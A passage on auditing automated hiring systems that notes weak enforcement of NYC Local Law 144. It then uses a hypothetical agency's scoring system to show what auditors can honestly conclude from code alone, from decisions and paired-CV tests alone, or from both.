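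The city had received two complaints in two years. This is weak evidence of compliance, because only 3 of the Comptroller's 12 test calls reached the right place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.

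### Three verdicts on the hiring system

Suppose the agency uses the rule-based points system without the school bonus, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied between January and September 2026. Auditors who had only the code could write:

> The auditors read the scoring code, settings and dependencies that the agency supplied on 5 October 2026. No rule in this code uses the applicant's sex, title or school, and the rules match the agency's published points table. A career break longer than twelve months lowers the score by 15 points. The auditors did not confirm that the agency uses this code, and they did not measure how many men and women the agency invites.

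For the learned version, the auditors could say that the network does not take sex as an input, but they could not say how it treats career breaks.

Auditors who had only past decisions and test results could write:

> Between January and September 2026, the agency invited 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, a gap of nine percentage points. The auditors also submitted 400 pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's sex, and both CVs in every pair got the same answer. They found no sign that the system uses sex directly. They do not know what caused the gap, and they cannot exclude the possibility that the system has a rule that none of the test CVs triggered.

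The claim that the system never uses sex would be too strong, because a test of 400 pairs would still have about a 5% chance of missing an effect on 0.75% of such CVs.

With both kinds of evidence, the auditors could write:

> The auditors rebuilt the program from the supplied code and confirmed that it matched the copy on the agency's server on 12 October 2026. The rebuilt program reproduced all 2,000 decisions from January to September. None of its rules uses the applicant's sex. When the auditors reran the same applications without the deduction for career breaks, the program invited 320 men and 320 women. The deduction therefore accounts for the whole nine-point gap among these applicants. The auditors did not assess whether the agency can justify the deduction.
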